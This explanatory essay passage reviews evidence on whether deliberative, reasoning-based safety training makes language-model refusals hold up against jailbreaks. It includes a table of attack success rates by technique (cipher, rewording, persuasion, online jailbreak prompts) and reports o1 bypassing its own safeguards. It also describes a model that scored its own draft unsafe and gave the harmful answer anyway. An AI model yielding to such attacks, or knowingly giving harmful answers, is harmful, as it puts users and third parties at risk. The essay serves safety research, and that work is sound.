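Outside readers found limits. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reported that o1 didn't reason about safety on every request and sometimes got confused in its reasoning and bypassed its own safeguards. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* noted that o1 scored only about 95% even on familiar kinds of refusal. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests came from a time when models didn't reason about rules, and attackers would probably adapt.

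### Is the gap closing?

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether reasoning makes refusals reach further. They trained the same Llama models on the same ordinary harmful requests, either to refuse directly or to reason about safety first. GPT-4o produced the reasoning using written guidelines, which the researchers removed before training, much as OpenAI had done. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer after training on the larger dataset.

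| Kind of request | 8B: direct refusal | 8B: reasoning | 70B: direct refusal | 70B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts circulating online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Rewording | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The cipher results are good evidence that a model can refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar form without examples of that form. Reasoning may help a model recognize a harmful request more than it helps the model resist a competing goal, but the evidence for this is mixed. Persuasion still worked about two times in five, yet reasoning also stopped nearly all the prompts circulating online, many of which set up a conflict between following instructions and refusing.

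Wang and colleagues argue that the directly trained models already had the knowledge they needed. When the researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each request and counted a failure only if none was safe, the failure rate on unfamiliar attacks fell by 60% on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that refused at random 2% of the time would refuse at least once in 128 answers about 92% of the time, whether or not it understood the request.

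Reasoning about safety didn't always lead to a refusal, either. In one example from an earlier version of the method, the model rated its own draft 0.0 for safety, the lowest possible score, and then gave the harmful answer anyway. The researchers had to train it separately to base its final answer on the score.

Methods that don't use written reasoning can also extend refusals. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two others that change a model's internal representations, applying all three to the same version of Llama 3. Persuasion succeeded 26% of the time against the reasoning method, but 4% and 2% of the time against the other two.

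The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* found that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained partly with deliberative alignment, resisted single attack techniques much better than combinations of them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, the version before safety training.

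If that is right, the order of training may matter as well as its breadth. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to help with anything and then teaches it what to refuse. Children start learning what not to do before they can follow most instructions. Dahl and Srinivasan describe how infants help and hit other people by their first birthday, and how their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval, so children already have some norms when new abilities develop. Developers could test whether order matters by training two models on the same safety examples, spread throughout training for one and saved until the end for the other, and comparing how often they refuse harmful requests written in a code that none of those examples used.
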